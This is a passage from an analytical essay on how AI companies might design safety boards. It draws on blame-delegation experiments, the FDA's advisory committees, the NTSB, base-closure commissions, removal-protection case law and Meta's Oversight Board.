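The measure also implies that a safety board known to approve almost everything would shift little blame from the company, because nobody expected it to refuse. In an invented example, a company proposes half of the harmful products it considers, and its board approves 95 per cent of those proposals. The chance that such a product reaches the public is 0.475 at first, 0.95 after the proposal and 1 after the approval. The board's approval adds only 0.05 of the total rise of 0.525, so the board bears about 10 per cent of the responsibility. If it approved only half of the proposals,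 the three figures would be 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and its share would be two thirds. An advisory council that the company ignores would bear no responsibility.

### Delegates with no real choice

Even the powerless intermediaries that Hill describes can draw blame away from a principal. In one version of the Zurich game, the delegate could choose only between two unfair splits. Recipients still punished dictators less for delegating than for choosing one of those splits themselves. They also punished the delegate more when the delegate chose than when the dictator did. This extra punishment disappeared when the delegate could only start a random draw between the two splits. People seem to blame someone for making a visible choice even if no option could have prevented the harm.

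That is bad news for outside experts who are asked to choose between two versions of a product they would rather not see released. It is weaker evidence about experts who only give advice, because even the powerless delegate made the last move, and the people it hurt could see that. Hill also doubts that these games measure blame well. Participants may resent getting the smaller share of the money without thinking that anyone did wrong.

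An intermediary can reduce a dictator's punishment even when observers can punish nobody else. In an experiment by Coffman (2011), which Bartling and Fischbacher describe, a dictator could share $10 with a recipient or take some or all of it from an intermediary, who then had to share whatever was left. An observer who saw every move could punish only the dictator. Dictators who took the full $10 left the intermediary with nothing to share, yet observers punished them less than they punished dictators who simply kept the money. The observers could not punish the intermediary instead, so they apparently judged the same act less harshly because it was less direct.

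Delegation may also change what people do. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) let principals either decide themselves how much money to share with a recipient or hire agents to decide for them, and recipients got less when agents decided. As Bartling and Fischbacher summarise the explanation, the principal feels less responsible and the agent feels that he is only carrying out orders. The equivalent at an AI company would be managers who propose riskier releases because they expect the board to catch any problem, and a board that approves them because it assumes managers would not propose anything dangerous.

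When recipients in Zurich could punish, delegation barely changed how often groups ended up with the unfair split (39 per cent with delegation, 38 per cent without). Delegates had little to gain from choosing unfairly, since those who did kept an average of 5.04 points after punishment, compared with 4.80 for those who chose fairly. Shifting blame to a board with real power can therefore do some good, because it gives the members a reason to refuse.

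### Delegating only the announcement

Companies often keep a decision and let someone else explain it. Garofalo and Rott (2018) tested this in *Shifting Blame?* with 868 participants in Barcelona and Valencia. They used the same two splits, now of 20 euros, but the decision maker always made the choice. In some versions the decision maker announced it, in others a spokesperson did, and in others the decision maker chose which of them would. Whoever announced an unfair split had to pick one of two ready-made messages. One expressed emotional regret, and the other cited a need for the money and suggested that the recipient would have done the same.

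Recipients punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily when the spokesperson announced the unfair split. The cause was the message rather than the use of a spokesperson itself. Spokespersons were more likely to choose the message of regret, and recipients punished that message more whoever delivered it. The effect disappeared in versions where recipients had to take the same amount from both players, so blame could not be shifted between them. Garofalo and Rott conclude that recipients saw the regret as an attempt to shift blame.

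Only 134 groups ended with an unfair split, spread over six versions of the game, so each comparison involves few groups. Still, the experiment is closer to an advisory council than the Zurich game is, because the original decision-maker kept the decision. It suggests that a company gains little by having respected outsiders speak for it after a failure, and may even lose if they sound sorry for something they did not decide.

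### Surveys about public services

The effects are much smaller when researchers ask citizens about failures of government. In *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*, James, Jilke and colleagues (2016) showed 1,000 people in England photographs of badly damaged streets in an imaginary town. They told everyone that local politicians funded the repairs. They then divided participants at random into four groups of 250, gave each group different information about who managed the work, and asked how much the politicians were to blame, from 0 to 100.

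| What participants learned | Average blame of politicians |
|---|---|
| Nothing about who managed the work | 75.4 |
| Politicians managed it day to day | 80.6 |
| A unit inside the local government managed it | 76.4 |
| A private company managed it under contract | 77.9 |

Participants blamed politicians 4.16 points less if an in-house unit managed the work than if the politicians did (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 7.80). Hiring a private company lowered blame by 2.70 points, too little to rule out chance. James and colleagues concluded that delegation to public managers protects politicians and contracting out does not. However, the two reductions did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that an in-house unit protects politicians better than a contractor does. Neither arrangement reduced blame compared with telling participants nothing about who managed the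 work. The clearest result is that politicians who say they manage a service themselves get more blame if it fails. The same may be true of a chief executive who promises to oversee safety personally.

Even the larger reduction was about 5 per cent of the blame, compared with 69 per cent of the punishment in Zurich. Differences in design could explain much of this gap. The politicians still paid for the service and chose who ran it, whereas the dictator who delegated had no further part in the decision. Survey participants also did not rate the contractor or the in-house unit, so they never had to divide blame between two parties.

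Walker, James and colleagues (2024), in *A cross-cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"*, repeated the experiment with 3,600 people, adding Hong Kong and South Korea to the original Western setting. This time contracting out did reduce blame, though the effects were generally weaker in East Asia. The two studies' results may differ less than their conclusions, because the English estimate also pointed towards less blame when contractors managed the work than when politicians did, and a larger sample can detect an effect that a smaller one misses.

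### Inquiries, commissions and accepting blame

Contractors do the work, whereas most safety boards review or advise. Public inquiries are a closer comparison, because ministers appoint outsiders to find out what went wrong rather than run the service. In *If They Get It Right*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2006) ran two online experiments with 474 British citizens to test two common beliefs: that appointing an inquiry protects the minister from blame, and that an inquiry's report sways the public more than other assessments because people find it more credible. The results supported neither. But James and colleagues cite later work by the same researcher in which inquiries did, under some circumstances, shift blame from ministers to government agencies. OpenAI should therefore not count on much protection from having put its safety committee in charge of the Hugging Face investigation.

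*Attitudes toward Delegation to Presidential Commissions* (Miller and Reeves, 2017) compared public approval of American presidents who acted alone with approval of those who handed the matter to a commission. Its four survey experiments found no significant difference, and respondents did not expect a commission's policies to work any better. The surveys measured approval of the president's action, not blame after a failure, so they are better evidence about trust than about whether delegation protects a leader from blame. If people feel the same about companies, announcing a safety board will earn little trust by itself, and the company will have to show what the board does.

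What leaders say after a failure may matter more than whom they appointed before it. Miller and Reeves used both invented and real crises, and found that accepting responsibility helped executives because people thought better of them as leaders. Nowlan's *Judging the blame game* (2025) examines how citizens react to blame shifting in public services. Loyalty can soften the reaction. In survey experiments on American legislators, shifting responsibility caused a backlash only among supporters of the other party. A company's admirers might likewise accept that its experts were at fault.

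### From players and politicians to AI companies

Experiments on companies are rarer. In *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020), participants read about an oil spill from a faulty rig. One company had made the decisions about the rig and another had installed it. Participants held the company that made the decisions more responsible. An AI company that keeps the final say over a release should therefore expect to remain the main target of blame, even if others helped carry out its plan. The story had no adviser, so the experiment did not test how much blame an adviser would attract.

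In one experiment on delegating to machines, people who had delegated a task that then went badly fared better if a machine had caused the failure than if a person had. This is the reverse of the Zurich result, where a die protected dictators less than a human delegate did. If a company replaced its human reviewers with an AI system, people might blame the system in a way they would not blame a die, but the experiment provides little evidence about boards made up of people.

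The Zurich game best matches a board with a veto, because the decision actually passes to the board and everyone can see who made it. If such a board approves a product that does harm, it will probably take a large part of the blame. The company might keep more of the blame than the dictators did, because it chooses its board. In Zurich the roles were assigned at random and the players were anonymous, and as Bartling and Fischbacher note, recipients had no reason to think that the dictator knew how the delegate would behave. A company that appoints agreeable people does know how they will behave, and outsiders may hold it responsible for the approval it arranged. Board members also differ from the delegates, who could not refuse the decision and earned as much from the unfair split as the dictator did. A board member can resign, and one with no financial stake in the company gains nothing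 from approving a launch.

The large shifts of blame in the laboratory are a poor guide to the effect of an advisory council, because a company with such a council still makes the decision itself. In the studies where leaders kept the decision, or only asked outsiders to look into a failure, this did not reliably protect them from blame, and in the spokesperson experiment the outsider's message made matters worse. Bartling and Fischbacher also did not test their remark about management consultants.

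How much blame a company can shift to its council depends largely on whether the public knows what the council was allowed to do. Every player in Zurich knew the rules and saw each move, whereas people outside an AI company mostly rely on the company's account. James and colleagues doubt that politicians could mislead citizens for long about who runs a widely used local service, because citizens can find out and have good reason to. Outsiders can't easily find out what an AI company's council advised in private, so the company could describe a launch as "reviewed by independent experts" and let people assume the experts had agreed to it.

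None of these experiments tested that case, but doing so would not be hard. Researchers could describe the same AI failure to several groups and vary only the board's role. One group would read that there was no board, a second that an advisory council had supported the launch, a third that the council had opposed it, and a fourth that a board with a veto had approved it. A fifth would read only that experts had reviewed the product. Participants would rate the company's blame and the board's blame separately. If the fifth group blamed the company as little as the fourth did, a company could get the protection of a powerful board without giving up any power.

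## What regulatory agencies and expert committees show

The experiments used small sums of money and invented failures. American public bodies have handled real cases about jobs, medicines and air crashes for decades, and their records show how often their decisions or advice were followed. Some can decide and others can only advise, but their written powers are a poor guide to their influence.

### Closing military bases

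A military base brings wages and customers to the surrounding area, so members of Congress fight to keep bases in their districts. In 1977 Congress made closures harder by requiring the Defense Department to study each major one at length, and opponents could challenge the studies in court. The Congressional Research Service's *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process* (2025) concludes that this law effectively stopped the department from closing domestic bases on its own. According to Roll Call's *Who Made Who* (2015), lawmakers tried several times in the 1980s to relax the restrictions. They then settled on an all-or-nothing vote on a list of closures drawn up by an independent commission.

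A hypothetical example shows how a majority of legislators can want to close bases and still close none. Suppose that closing ten bases would save taxpayers in each of 100 districts $10 million a year, but would cost each of the ten districts with a base $50 million. Ninety districts gain if all ten close. If legislators vote on one base at a time, however, keeping it open costs each district only $1 million and saves the district that has it from a $50 million loss. That district's member will fight hard to keep the base, and colleagues who may want the same favour one day have little reason to refuse, so exemptions accumulate until every base stays open.

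The new procedure removed the chance to bargain over individual bases. The Secretary of Defense proposed a list under published criteria, and Congress's auditors checked the data. The commission held open hearings and could remove bases from the list or add others. The president then had to accept the whole list or send it back. Once he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution within 45 days rejecting the entire list, and the president could veto that resolution. A member of Congress could therefore denounce a closure and vote against the list without stopping the base from closing.

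Congress authorised five rounds between 1988 and 2005, which together marked 424 bases or parts of bases for closure or reorganisation. On average, each round cut the department's infrastructure by about 5 per cent, measured by replacement cost. *Military Base Closures* (Else and Lockwood, 2006) states that the commission for the last round reported on 8 September 2005 and the president approved its list a week later. The department estimates that the closures save $12 billion a year, but government auditors doubted in 2022 that the estimate still held. By then the closures had cost about 50 per cent more than the commissions first expected.

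The military base closure commissions had real power, and they also gave members of Congress someone else to blame. The Congressional Research Service (2019) describes their purpose as insulating closures from the political considerations that had complicated earlier attempts. Nobody seems to have measured whom voters blamed, so the evidence is indirect. Closures stalled while members had to answer for each one and resumed when they no longer did. The end of the Cold War could also explain the first four rounds, which came as the armed forces were shrinking, but not the 2005 round, when budgets and forces were stable or growing.

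A company could copy the procedure by letting its safety board set the conditions for a release as a package, which would take effect unless the directors publicly rejected the whole package by a deadline. This would keep managers from bargaining away safeguards one at a time.

However, Congress kept control over whether a commission would exist. It granted the authority only for limited periods, the last of which ended in 2006, and refused the department's requests for another round in every budget from 2013 to 2018. A safety board whose mandate lapses unless the company renews it would have the same weakness.

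### The Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a medicine. It can first ask a committee of outside doctors and scientists to vote on the evidence, but it may ignore the result. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers the 409 meetings that the FDA's drug committees held from 2010 to 2021. The study was able to compare 298 votes with what the agency had done by November 2022.

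| Subject and result of the vote | Votes | Agency acted in line with the vote |
|---|---|---|
| New drug, in favour | 147 | 142 (97%) |
| New drug, against | 60 | 40 (67%) |
| New use of an approved drug, in favour | 36 | 33 (92%) |
| New use of an approved drug, against | 21 | 18 (86%) |
| Safety measures for a drug on sale | 26 | 23 (88%) |
| Withdrawal of an accelerated approval | 8 | 6 (75%) |
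| All | 298 | 262 (88%) |

An agreement rate of 88 per cent does not prove that the committees changed the agency's decisions. Daval and colleagues suggest that the advisers may instead have predicted what the agency would do anyway, or that the agency may have organised the committees to get the answer it wanted. A better test would record the agency's provisional view before each meeting and count how often it changed afterwards.

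There is some evidence against the suspicion that the FDA packs its committees. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* reports that half of the voting members at 88 meetings were temporary. If the agency used temporary members to secure results, their votes should match its decisions much more often than permanent members' votes do. The majority of temporary members agreed with the agency's eventual decision in 87.5 per cent of cases, and the majority of permanent members in 80.7 per cent, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The agency could still prefer agreeable people for both kinds of seat.

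The agency eventually approved 20 of the 60 new drugs that a committee had voted down, but this overstates how often it overruled its advisers, because new evidence may have appeared between the vote and the approval. The median wait for approval was 700 days after a negative vote, compared with 74 days after a positive one. Within a year of the vote, the agency had approved only 8 of the 66 drugs voted down. It seldom asked committees to review the new evidence, but when they voted again on six drugs they had first opposed, they supported all six.

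The best-known clash concerned aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In November 2020 the committee voted almost unanimously that the evidence did not show that the drug worked. The agency approved the drug the following June because it reduced deposits of a protein called amyloid in patients' brains, which the agency considered reasonably likely to help them. It had not put this argument to the committee. Three committee members resigned in protest. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues, which cites the case as a warning that overruling advisers without adequate justification can damage an agency's reputation.

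The committee could not stop the drug, but it was not blamed for it. The law requires these meetings to be open to the public except in unusual circumstances, so the members' votes were public. A company council that advises in private lacks this protection from blame, and the public may not understand why its members resign.

Openness did not give the committees control over when they met. They held 50 meetings in 2012, but only 18 in 2020 and 18 in 2021. Daval and colleagues cite earlier research that found a steeper fall in the share of new drugs sent to a committee before approval, from more than half in 2010 to 6 per cent in 2021. The agency also authorised a third dose of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine for the general population without consulting its vaccine committee again, which had declined to endorse the idea a few months earlier.

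A review of research on drug approvals, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, interprets the record as a sign that the agency uses committees to gain legitimacy and avoids them before controversial reversals. Daval and colleagues are more cautious. They note that the agency cites supportive votes in public, but suggest meetings may have declined because of their cost, the pandemic or greater use of internal reviews. Either way, the 88 per cent covers only the questions the agency chose to ask. A company that consulted its council on one launch in twenty, and always took the advice, could report perfect agreement. A council's record is more informative if certain events, such as a failed safety test, require the company to consult it.

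### The National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and major rail, road, marine and pipeline accidents. It then sends recommendations to regulators, manufacturers, trade associations and others who could prevent a repeat. The NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) states that the agency has no authority to regulate transport or take enforcement action.

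Even so, recipients have carried out 82 per cent of the more than 13,000 recommendations that NTSB has closed, or stopped tracking, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The rate has barely changed in decades. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* puts it between 80.5 and 82.5 per cent in every year from 1988 to 2008. Another 1,143 recommendations were still open in September 2025. If recipients refused all of them, the rate would still be about 75 per cent.

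Much of this influence comes from the NTSB knowing more than the people it advises. It sends its own investigators to accident scenes and has its own laboratories, which completed work on 529 flight recorders and other devices in 2025. It has excellent information and no veto, the reverse of the uninformed board in Aghion and Tirole's model. After a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB used flight data to look for earlier close encounters between planes and helicopters. It issued urgent recommendations within six weeks, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately.

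Publication makes those findings harder to ignore. The NTSB holds hearings, votes on major reports in public and names the organisations at fault, including other government agencies. After a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 over Oregon in 2024, investigators found that four bolts had been missing when the plane left the factory. The NTSB blamed Boeing's training and oversight, and said that ineffective supervision by the Federal Aviation Administration had contributed. Officials who reject a published recommendation know they will be blamed if the accident happens again, so their wish to avoid blame favours safety.

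The 82 per cent figure should be discounted somewhat, because the NTSB itself judges whether a response is acceptable and counts easy changes the same as hard ones. Its recent successes include persuading a trade association to tell members about a fire on a passenger boat. More demanding proposals can wait for years. Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air*, an investigation of aviation safety, found that some critical recommendations were never adopted, even as further deadly accidents occurred. Experts cited cost and competing priorities. A journalism centre's analysis, reported in Trains' *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026), found that the federal railway regulator had acted on 5 of 81 recommendations. At the end of 2025, the NTSB was still waiting for an acceptable response to 197 recommendations it had made to federal transport agencies and the Coast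 Guard.

An AI company could give its safety board powers to investigate and publish similar to those of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), without giving it a veto. The board would need its own technical staff, access to records and the right to report without the company's approval. It would probably still have less influence than the NTSB, because outsiders may never hear of an AI system's failure inside a company, whereas a plane crash is hard to hide. The NTSB can also appeal to regulators and legislators who can turn its advice into rules. In December 2025, for instance, Congress included several of the NTSB's proposals on protecting underwater pipelines in a bill.

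### Protection from dismissal

Congress moved the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation in 1974 so that investigators would not depend on an agency whose failures they might have to expose. It also limited the president's power to fire the NTSB's members. Democracy Forward, a legal organisation that represents a dismissed member, quotes the permitted reasons as "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." Many other American commissions have had the same rule, which is meant to let members decide against the president's wishes without losing their jobs.

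Even when commissioners are protected from removal, presidents and legislators control appointments and budgets. The Senate can refuse to confirm nominees, and a commission that needs a quorum cannot act if too many seats are empty. Protection also weakens when a member's term expires. In April 2026, two of the NTSB's four members were serving past the end of their terms, which the law allows until a successor arrives. The president could replace either of them, without having to show misconduct, by nominating someone the Senate would accept.

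In March 2025 President Trump directly challenged this protection by firing two members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies* quotes their dismissal letters, which called their service "inconsistent with my administration's priorities." The law did not allow the president to fire them over a policy disagreement. One of the two, Rebecca Slaughter, sued and relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision that had upheld the same protection for the same agency. A lower court ordered her reinstatement, but the Supreme Court suspended the order while it considered the case.

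On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled six to three against Slaughter and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone who exercises it must answer to the president, who must be free to fire them. In the majority's view, the FTC exercises executive power because it makes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies. The dissenters replied that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress had relied on independent agencies since 1887. They predicted chaos over which officials the ruling covered.

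The Court ruled only on the FTC, but the president can now probably fire members of dozens of similar commissions at will. These include agencies that protect people from discrimination at work and from unsafe products (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). The main exception is the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, whose governors kept their protection in *Trump v. Cook*, decided on the same day. That ruling was narrow, finding that the administration had not let a governor argue her case before firing her (Bomboy, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, 2026). The limits of the president's power are still in dispute, and CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* reports that an appeals court was due to hear a case about two immigration judges.

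The NTSB's legal position is unclear. It mostly investigates and advises, which is far from the FTC's work, but it also hears appeals against penalties imposed by the aviation regulator, and the Court treats judging cases within an agency as executive power. The administration dismissed the NTSB's vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025 and later told a court that his protection from removal was unconstitutional (Fortune, 2025). *Another NTSB Board Member is Prematurely Dismissed* (Epstein, 2026) reports that his lawsuit was still undecided in February 2026, when the Senate confirmed someone else to serve the rest of his term. Even a member with a strong legal case can be kept out of the seat while the courts decide.

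If board members can be dismissed for misconduct, someone impartial also needs to decide whether it took place. When the White House fired another NTSB member, Todd Inman, in March 2026, it cited reports of drinking on the job and harassing staff. Inman denied the allegations, according to PBS News' *White House says NTSB member Todd Inman fired over alleged misconduct* (2026). If a chief executive could both accuse a safety board member and rule on the accusation, the member would have little protection.

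Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority in *Slaughter*, pointed out a further danger. Congress might never have given these commissions such broad powers if it had known that presidents could fire their members. The commissions still have those powers, and Congress would probably need enough votes to override a veto to take them back. Similarly, if a safety board's members lost their protection from being fired but kept their authority to approve releases, the company's chief executive would control the approvals while the public still thought of the board as independent.

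### Copying independent agencies inside an AI company

In October 2024, before the ruling, Caputo argued in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that AI companies should borrow from agencies such as the Federal Reserve and the FTC. The Federal Reserve funds itself with interest on government securities, and its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, so no single president can quickly replace them all. Caputo wanted similar arrangements for the teams that assess dangerous capabilities, and independence at board level. Team members would have protection against removal, directors would ratify their appointments, and the company would set aside funding for their work that didn't depend on the company's continued growth.

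*Slaughter* concerns the president's constitutional powers, so it does not stop a company from doing any of this. Caputo also answered the objection that protected officials get in the way of legitimate leaders. An elected president is supposed to serve the public, so making officials independent of the president weakens democratic accountability. A company's executives are under pressure to make a profit, which can conflict with the public's interest in safety. The argument for protection is therefore stronger inside an AI company than inside a government.

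The comparison is weaker on enforcement. A president cannot rewrite the law that protects a commissioner, and *Humphrey's Executor* stood for about ninety years. A company's safety board exists only with the company's consent, so directors who can amend its charter can also remove its members' protection. A dismissed member could sue only if a contract or the company's rules gave them a right to enforce, and might win compensation without getting the seat back. To make the protection credible, the company would have to give someone else a say over changes to the charter, such as a state attorney general or the trustees of a separate fund.

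Caputo accepted that such bodies would slow companies down and that government regulation would still be necessary. Formal protection may not be enough either. OpenAI's directors used their legal right to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but within days he was back and most of them were leaving the board.

### Independence without a control group

Public records cannot show how much of a body's influence comes from its independence, because there is no record of the FDA judging the same drugs without its committees, or of the NTSB investigating the same air crashes while still part of the Department of Transportation. These four cases also come from one country, and each is prominent because it illustrates a particular design choice. A random sample would include many commissions whose reports nobody acted on. The cases therefore show that a body with a certain feature can have influence,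 but not how often such bodies do.

Base closures come closest to a fair comparison, because Congress tried to manage them with and without a commission. *Slaughter* may offer another. Researchers could check whether commissions that lost their protection from dismissal start ruling the president's way more often, and whether the Federal Reserve, which kept it, changes less. They would have to account for the president's new appointees and for the Federal Reserve's separate income and unusual standing. Commissioners may also have become more cautious as soon as the dismissals began in 2025, more than a year before the Court ruled.

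## Meta's Oversight Board: its powers and its record

No law requires Meta to have an Oversight Board. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the board's review of its first five years, traces the idea to 2018, when people were angry at Facebook (as the whole company was then called) over misused personal data and hate speech in Myanmar. The board chose its first cases in October 2020. It rules on what people may post on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, which is very different from judging whether an AI system is safe to release. But Meta designed the board with many features of an independent agency, and Meta and the board have disagreed in public for more than five years.

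### The company, the trust and the board

The Oversight Board's published charter (2023), bylaws (2025) and trust agreement (2025) set out its design. Meta pays into an irrevocable trust. The trust owns a small company, which employs the board's staff and signs a contract with each member. Meta therefore pays for the board without employing anyone who works there, and it cannot take back what it has already paid.

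Three to six individual trustees run the trust, and a professional trust firm handles the money. The Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed* lists six trustees, including a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court and a former dean of Yale Law School. The trustees appoint the board's members and approve its budget together with its co-chairs, but they may not interfere in cases.

Meta chose the first co-chairs, and together they chose the other founding members. Now a committee of members looks for candidates, the whole board votes on each one, and the trustees have 30 days to accept or reject the board's choice. Members serve three-year terms and can stay for at most nine years. The trustees can dismiss them only for breaking the code of conduct, not because of a ruling. The charter allows between 11 and 40 members, and the board had 20 in July 2026 (Oversight Board, 2026).

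Meta points out that it cannot fire board members. The trustees can, and Meta has more control over them. It appoints the trustees and names their chair. It can also tell a trustee to resign, without giving a reason, during the last six months of a term and the early months of the next one. Those periods add up to at least a third of every renewed three-year term. At any other time, Meta can remove a trustee if someone has filed a police complaint accusing them of serious misconduct, whether or not the complaint is true. A trustee who wants to stay has a reason to avoid annoying Meta, even if Meta never uses these powers.

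| Decision | Who makes it | Meta's part |
|---|---|---|
| Which cases to hear | A committee of board members | May refer cases |
| Whether a post stays up | The board | Must comply unless that could break the law |
| What to recommend | The board | Must reply publicly |
| Who joins the board | The board votes and the trustees appoint | May suggest candidates |
| Who becomes a trustee | Meta | Decides |
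| Changes to the charter | A majority of the trustees and of the board | Must also agree |
| Future funding | Meta | Decides |

The rule on changing the charter is unusually strong because Meta needs the agreement of both the trustees and the board. Meta can amend the part of the bylaws that lists its own duties, but it cannot remove a board power that way unless two thirds of the board's members consent. Meta could permanently give up its remaining powers over the trust by written notice, but it still holds them under the December 2025 agreement.

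The board still lacks the authority of a court. Douek (2024) observes in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* that the board's rulings technically bind no one and have force only as long as Meta agrees that they do. The trust agreement supports this reading, because in it Meta says only that it intends to follow the rulings.

### From a complaint to a ruling

If Facebook removes an artist's cartoon of a government minister, the artist must first appeal to Facebook. If that fails, she has 15 days to take the case to the board. A committee of board members has up to 90 days to decide whether to hear it, and prefers cases that could influence many later decisions. The board can also turn down cases that Meta refers.

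If the committee accepts the case, a panel of five members considers it, at least one of them from the region concerned. The board keeps their names secret for their safety. The panel reads the artist's statement and Meta's explanation, and can consult outside experts or ask Meta for more information. Meta may refuse if it decides that the panel doesn't reasonably need the information, that supplying it isn't technically feasible, or that it has legal, privacy or safety objections. The panel's draft decision then goes to the whole board, where a majority can send the case to a new panel.

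The board aims to publish its ruling within 90 days of announcing the case, and Meta then has seven days to restore the cartoon. The artist could therefore wait about six months after approaching the board. In urgent cases, the board rules within 30 days. It issues short summary decisions when Meta has already admitted a mistake.

Meta must also look for identical posts in similar circumstances, but it decides whether acting on them is feasible. It only has to consider and reply to the board's policy recommendations, such as a clearer rule on political satire. Facebook (2020) originally promised replies within 30 days, and the current bylaws allow 60.

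Many kinds of content are outside the board's authority, including private messages, WhatsApp and Facebook Marketplace posts. Just Security's early analysis, *Facebook Bylaws for Takedown Oversight Board*, noted that the board controlled its cases only within limits Facebook had set.

Meta has therefore given the board the most power over the decisions that matter least to its business, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts. Restoring one cartoon has almost no effect on a network that carries billions of posts a day, while changing the software that removes cartoons could be expensive. But a single post can cause enormous anger, so a company that wants to avoid blame has a reason to delegate these decisions.

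### Donald Trump's suspension

On 6 January 2021, while a mob was inside the US Capitol, President Trump posted a video and a written statement. He told the rioters to go home, but also called them "very special" and "great patriots". Facebook removed both posts and blocked him from posting for 24 hours. The next day it extended the block indefinitely, and two weeks later, the day after he left office, it referred the case to the board. Clegg, the company's head of global affairs, wrote in *Referring Former President Trump's Suspension From Facebook to the Oversight Board* (2021) that the board existed "to make the final call" on such questions and that Zuckerberg, the chief executive, could not overrule it.

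Facebook asked the board to uphold or overturn Trump's indefinite suspension and to advise it on suspending political leaders. Millions of people would be furious with either decision, which made the case ideal for Facebook if it wanted someone to share the blame. The case drew 9,666 public comments, of the more than 11,000 the board received across all its cases in its first five years.

The Oversight Board's *Case decision 2021-001-FB-FBR* (2021) gives the advice on political leaders that Facebook had asked for, but only partly settles the question of the suspension. The board agreed that the posts had broken a rule against praising people engaged in violence, and that the danger justified suspending the accounts. But the suspension was indefinite, and Facebook's published penalties included only removing a post, suspending an account for a fixed time or closing it permanently. The members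 wrote that "Facebook seeks to avoid its responsibilities" by inventing a vague penalty and then asking the board to resolve the matter. The board gave Facebook six months to choose a proper penalty and justify it.

The board had also asked Facebook 46 questions. Facebook refused to answer seven and answered two only in part. Some of the unanswered questions were about whether the design of its news feed had spread Trump's posts more widely and whether the company had studied this. Without the answers, the board found it hard to tell whether milder measures, taken earlier, might have been enough. The refusals also kept from the board information it needed to judge Facebook's own conduct. The board responded by recommending a full review of how Facebook might have contributed to the tensions behind the riot.

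Much of the reaction put responsibility back on the company. The headline on Ghaffary (2021) that day was *Trump is Facebook's problem, again*. In his reply, *Oversight Board Upholds Facebook's Decision to Suspend Donald Trump's Accounts* (2021), Clegg welcomed the board's support for the suspension but noted that it had not specified how long the suspension should last. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that a board member had described the company's internal rules on television as a shambles. Douek cites a New York Times report on lawmakers who instead attacked the board for upholding the ban.

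The public seems to have blamed the board for the part it decided and Facebook for the part the board handed back. This is roughly consistent with the Zurich experiment, although headlines are a weak measure of public blame. The main difference is that the delegates in Zurich had to choose, whereas the board could refuse and its members had their own reputations to protect. A company that wants to use respected people to deflect blame risks having them say publicly that it is doing so.

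A less flattering explanation is that the board was also avoiding blame. Douek argues that in its hardest cases it has too often ducked its responsibility to give a final answer, and the Trump ruling fits that description. The members had some excuse, since the current charter doesn't list setting the length of a suspension among their powers. But they could have overturned the suspension and told Facebook to start again.

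Facebook then set Trump's suspension at two years from 7 January 2021, and in January 2023 Meta announced that it would let him return. The Oversight Board commented on the announcement but did not make the decision. If Facebook referred the case so that someone else would decide Trump's future on the platform, the referral did not achieve that.

### The dispute over cross-check

The Trump case also showed how much the board depended on Meta for facts. Facebook told the members that it gave posts from some "high profile" accounts an extra internal review, called cross-check, to reduce mistakes. It also said it had never had a general rule that was more permissive towards political leaders. The board was not satisfied, and recommended that Facebook explain the system publicly and report how often cross-check decisions were wrong compared with ordinary ones.

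In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported, based on documents copied by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, that cross-check covered millions of users and had allowed some of them to break the rules without the usual consequences. Facebook had told the board that the system affected only a small number of decisions. The following month the board complained publicly that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming" and had mentioned cross-check in the Trump case only after the board asked about Trump's treatment. Facebook conceded that its description had been misleading and asked the board for a formal opinion on the programme.

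With more information from the company, the board could finally explain how the system worked. Rule-breaking posts by well-known users had stayed up for days, and sometimes weeks or months, while they waited for extra checks, often during the period when the most people saw them. Meta admitted to the board that a "lack of governance" had let some users escape enforcement. The board made 32 recommendations. Meta later reported that the time needed to resolve 90 per cent of cross-check reviews had fallen by 96 per cent between the second half of 2022 and the first half of 2023.

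This is probably the board's best result and the clearest evidence of its weakness. Its members had asked about the right programme months before the leak but could not check Meta's answer. They depended on an employee to copy documents and give them to a newspaper, whereas the National Transportation Safety Board can send its own investigators to a crash.

### January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end fact-checking in the United States, relax its rules on hate speech and stop searching proactively for many kinds of rule-breaking. Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta's new hate speech policies* notes that he once justified the board by saying that Facebook "should not make so many important decisions" about speech on its own. But Meta did not consult the board about these changes, according to Engadget's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board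 free just yet*, and Zuckerberg reportedly led the push himself after meeting President-elect Trump.

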